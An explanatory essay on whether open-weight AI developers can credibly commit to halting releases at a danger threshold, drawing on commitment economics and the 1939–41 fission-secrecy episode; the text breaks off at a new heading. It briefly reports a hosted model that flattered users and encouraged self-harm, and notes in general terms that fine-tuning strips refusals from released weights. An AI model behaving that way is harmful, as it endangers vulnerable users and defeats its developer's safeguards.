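# Can openness policies credibly commit to stopping at a danger threshold?

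## What does a promise to stop publishing say?

An openness policy is a rule by which a developer or scientist decides what to release to everyone. AI developers usually release a model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned, while scientists usually publish a paper describing a method that others can repeat. Some people who favour openness also promise to stop once the thing they would be publishing becomes too dangerous. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, made such a promise on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024. He said Meta was "very pro open source" but had not committed itself to releasing everything it made. If there came "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of", and Meta felt that a release would be irresponsible, he said, "then we won't."

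Patel asked what such a change might look like. Zuckerberg found this hard to answer in the abstract, because a product can misbehave in many ways and most are tolerable if the company can mitigate them. For him the question was "what things would we not be able to mitigate". Patel pointed out that if the mitigation is extra training that teaches a model to refuse, anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. "That's true," Zuckerberg replied, and he granted that people acting in bad faith would try. He thus offered a criterion but no specific threshold, and agreed that an open release weakens the criterion.

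His statement is a release commitment, a public statement of the conditions under which someone will or will not publish. The danger threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the speaker says publication will stop or change. Whether others should believe such a commitment depends a good deal on its wording and on what a developer gives up by publishing.

### What a release of weights gives away

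Training a language model means gradually adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The largest open models now have nearly three trillion of them. Producing the weights is the expensive part. Anyone who has the file containing them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's help. A model is hosted, or closed, if the developer keeps the file on its own machines and lets customers send requests over the internet. It has open weights if the developer publishes the file, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model.

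Open source strictly requires more than open weights. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, an open-source model should also come with enough code and information for outsiders to study and modify the system, whereas an open-weight release can leave the training data and development history opaque. Zuckerberg and many others use the two terms interchangeably. The question of stopping concerns the weights.

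A developer can withdraw a model it hosts but cannot recall weights it has published. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI also published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have stopped offering the file, but nobody has a reliable way to stop people from using or sharing the copies they already have.

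A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, and it also loses much of its control over how the model is used. Many safeguards are filters that screen requests and answers from outside the model, and a user who runs the model at home can leave them out. Refusals are part of the model itself, but fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples, can remove them. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models for that purpose and shared them. Casper and colleagues conclude that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a developer can at best make this onerous. The operator of a hosted model can monitor requests for misuse and enforce its rules of use, but the publisher of weights generally cannot see how people use the model.

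Supporters of openness accept all this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026), an open letter in favour of open-weight models signed by more than 270 companies and organisations, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Much the same is true of a scientific paper. A journal can retract it, but readers keep what they have learned. They may still need a laboratory and some skill to use it.

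### The case for openness

A cautious developer could avoid the problem by keeping everything closed from the start. But there are serious arguments against doing so, and without them a promise to stop publishing later would make little sense.

The signatories of the Microsoft letter argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while open weights allow "a broad community of researchers and developers to examine their behavior". Meta says in *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, a summary of its safety policy, that it expects to judge risk better because it learns from independent assessments of its models. There is some evidence for this. Casper and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, credit the open release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

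The letter's signatories care at least as much about competition in the market, which they write "is what keeps the gains of AI broadly shared". Startups and universities can build on an open model without training their own or paying a leading laboratory for every task, and customers don't have to worry that a single supplier will lock them in.

Zuckerberg spent longest on the danger of concentrated power. He told Patel that a concentration of AI "has the potential to be as dangerous as it being widespread", and drew an analogy with computer security. Someone who travelled back two years with today's knowledge of software flaws could break into almost any system, and a government or company whose AI was far ahead of everyone else's might have the same advantage. Open-source software has helped with the ordinary version of this problem because many people test the code and everyone can adopt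 the fixes. Zuckerberg hoped that widely shared AI would similarly keep the strong in check. He made the argument again in August 2026, in an essay reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026), on the day Meta released an open model small enough for a personal computer.

Developers who make these arguments may also have commercial reasons to continue publishing, apart from the public benefit, though that doesn't make the arguments wrong. Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open models, can keep selling access to its hosted versions after it releases the weights, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American. Zuckerberg has said that releasing Llama, Meta's family of open models, "doesn't undercut our revenue" in the way it would for companies that sell access.

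The weakest step is the claim that spreading a capability helps defenders at least as much as attackers. The letter's signatories say that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers, which is plausible for software, where a defender can find and repair a flaw quickly. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops closed models, replied that biology may work the other way. He said a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with easily obtained materials, while defending a population takes years even in the best case. When Patel raised the same worry in 2024, Zuckerberg answered that a weaker AI would have trouble breaking into a system guarded by a stronger one. Pressed on biological weapons, he admitted, "I don't know that everything in the world is like that."

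Yet Amodei also calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". So the two camps agree about harmless models but disagree about where harmlessness ends and who should find out. A promise to stop later is consistent with that agreement. The developer gets the benefits of openness while its models are weak and puts off the drawbacks of closure until its models become dangerous. Whether it will still be willing to accept those drawbacks then is a separate problem. The delay may be short. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the closed frontier by only 6 to 12 months, and in July 2026 Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the British government's AI Security Institute had found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed during the year.

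### Four kinds of release commitment

Commitments to stop differ mainly in who decides that the moment has come, and by what yardstick.

In his 2024 statement, Zuckerberg left each decision to later judgement, saying he would look at each release, see what Meta and others were observing, and then "make our assessment". In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*), which again commits him only to taking care. In practice, one person can make such a judgement. According to Fortune (2024), Zuckerberg consulted people on every side before Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, then made the decision himself. Yann LeCun, a senior AI scientist at Meta, recalled him saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

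A fixed capability line is a level of ability that the developer writes down before building the model. Such lines are usual in frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which companies tie levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards or to a halt. Meta (2025) adopted such a framework in February 2025 and marked as "Do not release" any model that would give significant help towards a catastrophe, for instance by automating a break-in at a well-defended company. This is much firmer than a feeling about responsibility, but it still requires judgement. Meta concedes in a footnote that no definitive measure of such help exists, and it leaves the final assessment to senior managers. The company can also redraw its own line. In a second version, Meta replaced the test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack with whether it would "substantially contribute" to one.

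Other developers set their limits relative to their rivals. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) instead gives the company's point of comparison as closed models that have been public for at least three months. The difference matters because closed models are generally ahead. In both accounts, the limit rises as other developers release more capable models.

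An outside authority could also draw the line instead of the developer. Amodei has proposed that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, pass mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, but his proposal binds nobody. Governments have other instruments, such as export controls, but these too are limited because published weights cannot be recalled. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, though only at the right chokepoints. It is also unclear where the Chinese government, which has jurisdiction over many of the strongest open models, would draw the line. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability", and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight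 Models?*, judges that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them.

### What the line measures

Two developers can adopt the same wording and still mean different things by danger, depending largely on whether they count their safeguards. Pre-mitigation risk is the risk a model would pose with no safeguards applied. Residual risk is the risk the developer judges to remain after applying safeguards in a given form of deployment. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, companies commonly consider pre-mitigation risk first, asking whether the model has abilities that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards, and then residual risk, asking whether training or deploying the model is acceptable (*FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds*, 2025). METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared company frameworks and noted that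 there is no consensus on what "acceptable" means.

For a hosted model, the two figures can differ widely, since filters and monitoring may remove much of the danger. For open weights they should be close, because users can discard the filters and train away the refusals. A developer that reports a low residual risk for an open release therefore needs to explain which safeguards would still work against a determined user. Removing dangerous material from the data before training is one candidate, but Casper and colleagues find the evidence for it mixed.

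Risk is hard to measure directly, so developers use substitutes. For biological dangers, the most common is a capability threshold, which Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes as less direct than a risk threshold but easier to measure. Uplift, a closely related measure, is how much a model improves a person's ability to carry out a harmful task beyond what their existing tools allow. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what is already publicly available.

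A model's measured uplift can depend heavily on the baseline, as an invented example shows. Suppose that novices complete some harmful task 10% of the time with only a search engine, 50% of the time with the best open model already in circulation, and 53% of the time with a new model. The new model's uplift is 43 percentage points over the search engine but only 3 over the existing open model. A developer that used the first baseline would hold the model back, while one that used the second would probably publish it. If ten developers in turn each add 3 points, each can truthfully call its contribution small, yet the success rate rises from 50% to 80%. A marginal standard, which counts only the uplift over existing open models, is reasonable because withholding what everyone already has protects nobody, but it sets no level at which publication must stop.

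### Four tests

A promise to stop publishing can fail at several distinct points. The same four tests apply to a physicist's secret and a company's model.

| Test | What passing it requires |
|---|---|
| Specified | The publisher stated the line in advance, so that an outsider could check it. |
| Recognised | The publisher saw, before publication, that the work had reached the line. |
| Honoured | Publication stopped. |
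| Effective | The stop kept the thing from spreading for long enough to matter. |

Published model weights cannot be recalled, so a developer has to stop before it publishes a dangerous model. If the operator of a hosted model discovers a dangerous ability a month after launch, it can still withdraw the model, although the public has been exposed for that month. A developer that makes the same discovery a month after publishing weights can hold back only the next model. This makes it attractive to publish in stages, by model size or by group of users, and to review what has been learned before each new stage. Casper and colleagues recommend partial access before a full open release for this reason.

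Passing one test does not guarantee passing the next. A developer may write down an exact line and then fail to notice that a model has reached it, perhaps because its testers examined the model as shipped and never tried the fine-tuning that an attacker would use. It may see that the model has reached the line and publish anyway, or move the line first. It may also stop as promised, but if a competitor releases an equivalent model a few months later, the world is hardly safer. A promise that fails the first test may still pass later ones. Zuckerberg specified nothing in 2024 that an outsider could check, yet Meta could still hold back a dangerous model. Outsiders would have had no way to predict that decision, and if Meta published instead, they would have no way to show that it had broken its word.

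Many promises to stop publishing have never been tested in practice, because the work has not reached the danger threshold. The developers who made them have kept their word so far, but they have not had to give anything up to do so. Cases are informative when someone had a result and had reasons both to publish it and to fear it.

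## What would make such a promise believable

A developer that promises to stop at a danger threshold usually does so while its models are weak and stopping would require no sacrifice. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer will have a finished product, customers waiting for it and rivals close behind. Outsiders judging the promise must predict what the developer will want to do then, which may differ from what it sincerely wants now. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly in the context of house sales, inflation and nuclear war.

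### Why a sincere plan can fail

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government prefers that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. But if people build anyway, protecting them becomes the best policy. People can foresee this, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the levees. Patents raise the same difficulty. A government offers inventors a monopoly so that they will invent, but once an invention exists, society gains most by letting anyone copy it.

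Economists call this time inconsistency: a plan is best to announce now but no longer best to carry out when the moment comes. Kydland and Prescott showed how it arises with two periods. Let π₂ be the policy in the second period, and x₁ and x₂ what other people do in the first and second. A policymaker who decides afresh in the second period takes x₁ as settled and chooses the best π₂ from there. But people chose x₁ partly by guessing π₂, so the best overall plan has to count that influence as well. In the algebra it is an extra term,

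(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)],

where S is social welfare. The first factor is the effect of the later policy on earlier behaviour, and the bracket is what that behaviour is worth. A policymaker who decides afresh leaves the term out, and unless it happens to be zero, the result is worse for everyone. Nobody in the model is stupid or dishonest, and everyone agrees about what is good.

A promise to stop publishing dangerous models benefits a developer mostly before any such model exists. Because of the promise, lawmakers may put off regulation, cautious researchers may take jobs at the company, and critics may tolerate the release of weaker models. By the time a dangerous model exists, the developer has already had these benefits, and keeping its word cannot earn them again.

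### Tying one's hands

One way to make a promise believable is to change one's own incentives in advance. Schelling (1980) imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he will not go above $16,000. Saying so achieves little, but he could make an enforceable bet with a third person that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. He can show the seller the bet and truthfully say that he will not go above $16,000.

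Schelling pointed out that the seller can try to undo this device by offering the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet. A commitment therefore holds only if whoever can cancel it refuses to do so, and a developer's promise is often weak for this reason. It protects the general public, who are scattered and mostly unaware of it, while the people close enough to release the developer from it, such as its board, investors and users, may well prefer publication.

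A company can also stake its reputation on keeping its promise. According to Schelling, this requires an audience that knows the original position and sees the outcome. A developer that tests its models in private and announces only that they passed puts little of its reputation at risk.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a leader can back up words with costs. A leader who ties his hands faces a penalty later, but only if he fails to follow through. A leader who sinks costs spends money at the outset, for instance by mobilising troops, and can't recover it whatever he does next. A developer that spends heavily on a safety team and months of testing has sunk costs. The spending is some evidence of sincerity, since a company that cared nothing about the danger would be less likely to pay for it. But unlike a penalty for breaking the promise, it doesn't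 affect the developer's choice when the model is ready, because the money is gone either way.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this brings a greater risk of war. Fearon found it puzzling that the reasoning against bluffing does not seem to apply in every real case.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two kinds of cost. Installment costs are fixed payments that fall due later. Reducible costs are payments made now that the signaller can recover by doing as it said, such as a deposit that a developer gets back if it withholds a dangerous model. Quek tested each kind and found that signals generally improved credibility only when the cost was high, but reducible costs helped even when they were low.

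Reputational damage alone may not deter a company from breaking such a promise. *The Cost of Empty Threats (2011)* finds that domestic audiences care about their country's reputation largely regardless of whether its leader made an explicit threat, and that leaders are rarely punished at home for breaking one. If people treat companies the same way, they will judge a dangerous release by its consequences and largely ignore the broken promise.

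Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that states avoid tying their hands and make flexible commitments instead, because they fear that a binding one will drag them into the wrong war. A developer similarly fears withholding a model that turns out to be harmless or that a rival matches a month later. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it cited rivals who would carry on regardless. The fear is reasonable, but if a developer can set its promise aside to avoid a needless stop, it can also do so when stopping is necessary.

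### How large the penalty has to be

A small model with invented numbers makes the problem more exact. Let B be what the developer gains by publishing, H the harm that publication would do to society, and c the share of that harm that the developer bears, whether through lawsuits, lost customers or its managers' own concern. Let q be the chance that an equivalent model will soon be public anyway, in which case holding back prevents nothing. P is the penalty for breaking its word. The developer stops only if

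P + c(1 − q)H > B.

Suppose B = 100, c = 0.05 and H = 4,000. If nobody else is close, q is 0, and the developer would bear 0.05 × 4,000 = 200 in harm by publishing to gain 100, so it stops without needing a promise. If q is 0.7, the harm term falls to 0.05 × 0.3 × 4,000 = 60, and the developer publishes unless the penalty exceeds 40.

| Chance q of an equivalent model | Harm term c(1 − q)H | Penalty needed to stop publication |
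|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | None |
| 0.5 | 100 | Anything above 0 |
| 0.7 | 60 | More than 40 |
| 0.9 | 20 | More than 80 |

Unlike the developer, society bears the whole harm. At q = 0.7, publication adds an expected harm of 0.3 × 4,000 = 1,200 for a gain of 100. This harm falls below the gain only when q exceeds 0.975. A binding promise is useful when q is between 0.5 and 0.975, because in that range a developer that faces no penalty will publish a model that does more harm than good.

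The cost of training does not appear in the formula, because the developer has already paid it. Suppose training cost 50 and q is 0.7. If the developer knew beforehand that the model would be dangerous, it would expect 100 − 60 − 50 = −10 from training and publishing it, so it would not train it. If it discovers the danger only after training, it compares a gain of 100 with a harm of 60 and publishes. Its values are the same in both cases, but the promise is much easier to keep before training than after.

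The value of q also depends on what developers expect of one another. Suppose there are only two developers at the frontier, each with the numbers above. If each is sure that the other will hold back, q is 0 and both stop. If each is sure that the other will publish, q is 1, the harm term vanishes, and both publish. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, so a credible promise by one developer to stop can move both to the safer outcome.

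The model leaves out several things that matter:

- **Public benefits:** Publication may help researchers and small companies in ways that the developer's own gain does not capture.
- **Other ways to sell:** B is properly the gain over the next best option. If the developer could earn 70 of its 100 by hosting the model, B is only 30, and at q = 0.7 it stops unaided.
- **Detection:** A penalty deters only if outsiders can establish the breach. If they have a one-in-four chance of doing so, a penalty of 40 has to become 160.
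- **Time:** A delay may give defenders time to prepare even if an equivalent model is certain to follow.

### The value of waiting

The model also assumes that the developer knows how harmful its AI system is. But the developer usually has to decide whether to release the weights before it is sure, and it cannot take them back if it guesses wrong.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed a decision of this kind, in which a landowner must choose whether to develop wild land before knowing its value undeveloped. The owner can wait and still build next year, but cannot restore the wilderness after building. Economists call the advantage of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

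Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Publishing it brings benefits of 100 whether or not it is dangerous, and harm of 400 if it is. Publishing today is worth 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 20 on average, so a simple weighing of benefits against harms favours publishing. Now suppose a test would show whether the model is dangerous, but waiting for the result would reduce the benefits to 90. If the developer publishes only after a clean result, the expected value is 0.8 × 90 = 72. Waiting without running the test and then publishing yields 90 − 80 = 10, which is worse than publishing at once, so the delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses it to learn more about the danger.

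The developer may still refuse to wait. If it collects all the benefits and bears 5% of the harm, its expected share of the harm from publishing today is 0.2 × 0.05 × 400 = 4, which leaves it with 96. Waiting would leave it with at most 90. Most of the value of the information goes to other people, while the developer bears the loss from the delay.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about the land would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, also considered information that comes only from development. Similarly, some facts about an AI model may emerge only when many people use it, in which case a developer that withholds the model learns less by waiting than the simple calculation suggests. A limited release that the developer can still reverse would be better, if it can reveal the same facts.

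### When one mistake is enough

Even if every developer tests carefully and means well, some will misjudge the result. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group of people who care only about the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on private judgement, the group takes the step more often than it should, because one person who overrates the benefits is enough to make it happen. Armstrong (2016) began *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

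Suppose ten developers each hold an equivalent dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten get it right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 65%.

These mistakes also weaken the incentive to stop for developers that judge the danger correctly. When one developer recognises the danger, the chance that at least one of the other nine publishes is still 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. Using that figure as q in the earlier model reduces the harm term from 200 to about 77, below the gain of 100. A developer that would have stopped if it were alone now needs a penalty of about 23 to stop, even though nobody has acted in bad faith.

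The 65% figure assumes that the ten developers judge independently. If they all relied on the same test and always reached the same verdict, the chance of a mistaken release would be only 10%. Pooling judgements can help for a similar reason, and Bostrom and his co-authors argue for a principle of conformity. Others think the worry is overdone, as the title of one forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, suggests. Giving every developer a veto can also block harmless releases. If all ten had to approve one and each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, it would go ahead only 35% of the time. For model weights, however, wrongly withholding them is easier to correct than wrongly releasing them, because the developer can still publish them later.

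### When nobody knows where the line is

Developers might find it easier to stop together if they all agreed on where the danger began. The best evidence on this comes from laboratory games about climate change. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students in Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1.00 each, and contribute them to the group. Each chip contributed earned every member €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, knowing that neither was binding.

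In half the groups, the students knew that the threshold was exactly 150 chips. Of these 20 groups, 18 avoided the loss, and knowing its exact size made no significant difference. The other 20 groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and none of them avoided the loss. Their members proposed higher targets, about 166 chips on average against 150, but contributed only about half as many chips as members of the groups that knew the threshold.

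The incentives account for much of this. If the threshold is exactly 150 and nine people have each given 15 chips, the tenth can prevent the loss for everyone by giving 15 too. His last five chips cost €5 and protect him from losing €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip cuts the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to him. Including the €0.05 that every chip earns, he gets back €0.20 for an expensive chip that costs €1.00. He therefore does better by leaving the expensive chips to the others, who face the same incentive.

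An expensive chip is worth buying only if 0.05 + 15/R is at least 1, where R is the width of the range. This means R can be at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with 500 students and five ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

| Where the threshold lay | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
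|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 figures, so the new evidence is in the middle three. Cooperation collapsed between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicted. The last column is the most relevant to release commitments. The students could pledge freely in every condition, but how many kept their pledges depended on how precisely they knew the threshold.

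Narrowing the uncertainty later may help a little. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 240 people play a similar game over ten rounds in groups of six. Some groups began with a very uncertain threshold and unexpectedly received a more precise warning halfway through. The warning improved cooperation, though not reliably, when it placed the threshold within 10% of its central value, but not when it placed it within 30%.

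Students playing for a few euros are only a rough guide to how companies behave, and the AI problem is probably harder than the game. The €15 loss fell equally on every player, whereas a developer may bear only a small part of the harm it causes. Generous players could make up for a selfish one by buying extra chips, but nine developers that hold back can't make up for a tenth that publishes. Also, no one knows the dangerous level of capability to within 10%. A developer can write an exact number into its policy, but its rivals have less reason to respect that number because they don't know that disaster begins there.

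### Slow tests and fast models

Better measurement would narrow the uncertainty, but it takes time, and models improve meanwhile. For example, if capability on some agreed scale doubles every four months and a careful study of uplift takes eight, capability doubles twice during the study. If the study finds that the model tested has just reached the danger threshold, the developer's newest model is by then four times as capable. In general, capability overshoots the threshold by a factor of 2^(t/d), where t is the length of the study and d is the doubling time. With the same doubling time, a two-month study would give an overshoot factor of about 1.4.

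The developer can avoid publishing a dangerous model by holding each model back until the study of that model is finished. But then every model it publishes is eight months old, which reduces B and tempts the developer to skip the study. If it instead publishes its newest model based on results for an older one, it needs a wide margin. With these figures, it would have to stop when a tested model reached a quarter of the dangerous level. Barrett and Dannenberg similarly warned that early signals of a climate tipping point may arrive too late to do much about it.

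### Terms that would bind

Schelling advised anyone making a threat to leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in carrying it out. If the limit is vague, both sides will look for a reason to conclude that nobody has crossed it. A developer and its users have the same incentive when a popular model nears the danger threshold. The threshold should therefore depend on something outsiders can observe, even if that is only a proxy for the danger. A score on a named test, measured after testers have tried to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, would work better than a finding that the model gives "significant" help.

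A believable promise also needs a fixed baseline. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies. Schelling noted that it had not settled how much each country would otherwise receive, so nobody could have checked whether it kept its word. The same problem arises when a developer promises to withhold any model with a large marginal risk without naming the models it will use for comparison.

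Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that departures are obvious, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that new economic rules take effect only after two years. A developer could similarly delay any loosening of its threshold until after its next model, so that it could not relax the threshold for a model it had already trained.

The penalty must exceed B − c(1 − q)H, using the values on the day of release, when rivals may be much closer than they were when the promise was made. Someone who gains nothing from publication should control the penalty. Schelling observed that a company's "right" to be sued is a power to make promises, since nobody would lend to a borrower they could not take to court. Whether courts, regulators or contracts can give AI developers that power is a separate question.

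Schelling also advised against making a threat depend on one critical point. A series of small penalties for small steps is easier to believe than one enormous penalty at the end, and carrying out the early ones builds a record of following through. A developer might lengthen its testing period at a first level of capability, restrict access to vetted users at a second and withhold the weights at a third. It would give up little by taking the early steps, and outsiders could see whether it took them. Because testing is slow, the steps would need to begin well below the dangerous level anyway.

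Finally, the promise has to account for what rivals release. A clause that frees the developer once someone else has published an equivalent model makes the promise easier to keep and therefore easier to believe. But if every developer adopts that clause, the first one to mistakenly publish such a model frees all the others from their promises.

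## Did physicists and geneticists stop in time?

In March 1939 physicists at Columbia University asked a journal to hold back their papers on uranium. Within days they learned that a team in Paris had published much the same result, and Enrico Fermi, Columbia's leading nuclear physicist, saw no further point in waiting.

The result concerned neutrons. A neutron that strikes a uranium nucleus can split it. Physicists had discovered this process, called fission, only three months earlier. If each fission frees more than one new neutron, the reaction can sustain itself. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about such a chain reaction since 1933. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed Szilard's campaign for secrecy from letters and interviews. By 1935 Szilard was proposing that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other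 countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late" to take any.

### The appeal of 1939

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris team, warning that fission might release neutrons and that this might lead to extremely dangerous bombs. He said he would send a cable if the physicists in New York agreed to restrict publication. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, saying that every nuclear laboratory was probably working on fission, but he did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

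The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They finished writing it up on 15 March, the day German troops entered what remained of Czechoslovakia, but still sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to have the papers delayed. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality but agreed to follow the majority. When the news from Paris arrived, Szilard argued that there was still something to hide, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which largely determines whether a chain reaction is possible.

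On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would submit papers as usual, so that the submission date would establish their claim to the discovery, but the journals would not print them until the danger had passed. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

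Joliot called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late, because the American press had already reported on neutrons seen in Washington. Szilard answered that these neutrons were a harmless side effect of fission. Joliot replied the same day: "Question studied my opinion is to publish now." *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, attributes his refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* instead. Weart is more reliable here because he had the cables, and he treats the press report as only one of several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. He feared losing both the credit and the money he needed to develop nuclear power. He found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, was promoted by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Like Fermi and Bohr, he also thought that a bomb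 was many years away, if it was possible at all.

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart considers the failure of Szilard's effort disastrous. That may be a little strong, since fission itself was public knowledge and other laboratories would eventually have counted the neutrons. But only Paris and Columbia were then trying to count them, and an agreement between the two might have delayed the German letters by some months.

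Szilard proposed a commitment but could not get Joliot's team, the only other one that mattered, to join it, so Joliot broke no promise.

### Breit's committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals continued to publish on it. Szilard withheld his paper on reactor design in February 1940. He also pressed the American government's uranium committee to act on secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications before they had made a name. At a committee meeting in April, an admiral replied that the physicists might censor themselves.

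Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and that spring he became chair of its new subcommittee on uranium. He asked journal editors to send him any papers they were unsure about publishing, circulated each one to the members by post, and then told the editor whether to print it. Authors could expect eventual publication with the original date. No law required any of this. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the physics laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the arrangement six months earlier, but that America was now "essentially on a war basis".

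One important paper appeared anyway. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a manuscript predicting that uranium-238, the common form of the metal, would turn into a new element inside a reactor, and that this element could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unwittingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of that process, the production of neptunium. Scientists from as far away as Britain protested. According to Weart, McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work with fission. They could hardly have learned of the connection from Turner's paper, which Szilard had just helped to suppress.

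From then on the embargo held. In January and March 1941, Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted two letters on the discovery of plutonium, which were not published until April 1946. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes the correspondence that led to the release of these letters and other papers on a list of 18 that their authors had voluntarily withheld. The delay did little harm to the careers of Seaborg and McMillan, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

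It is less clear how far this was self-restraint. The Smyth Report praises the scientists for a "purely voluntary" arrangement, but the Nuclear Museum credits Vannevar Bush, head of a government research committee created in June 1940, with blocking further articles on uranium. The government had also taken an interest by the time Seaborg had any findings to withhold.

### What the silence achieved

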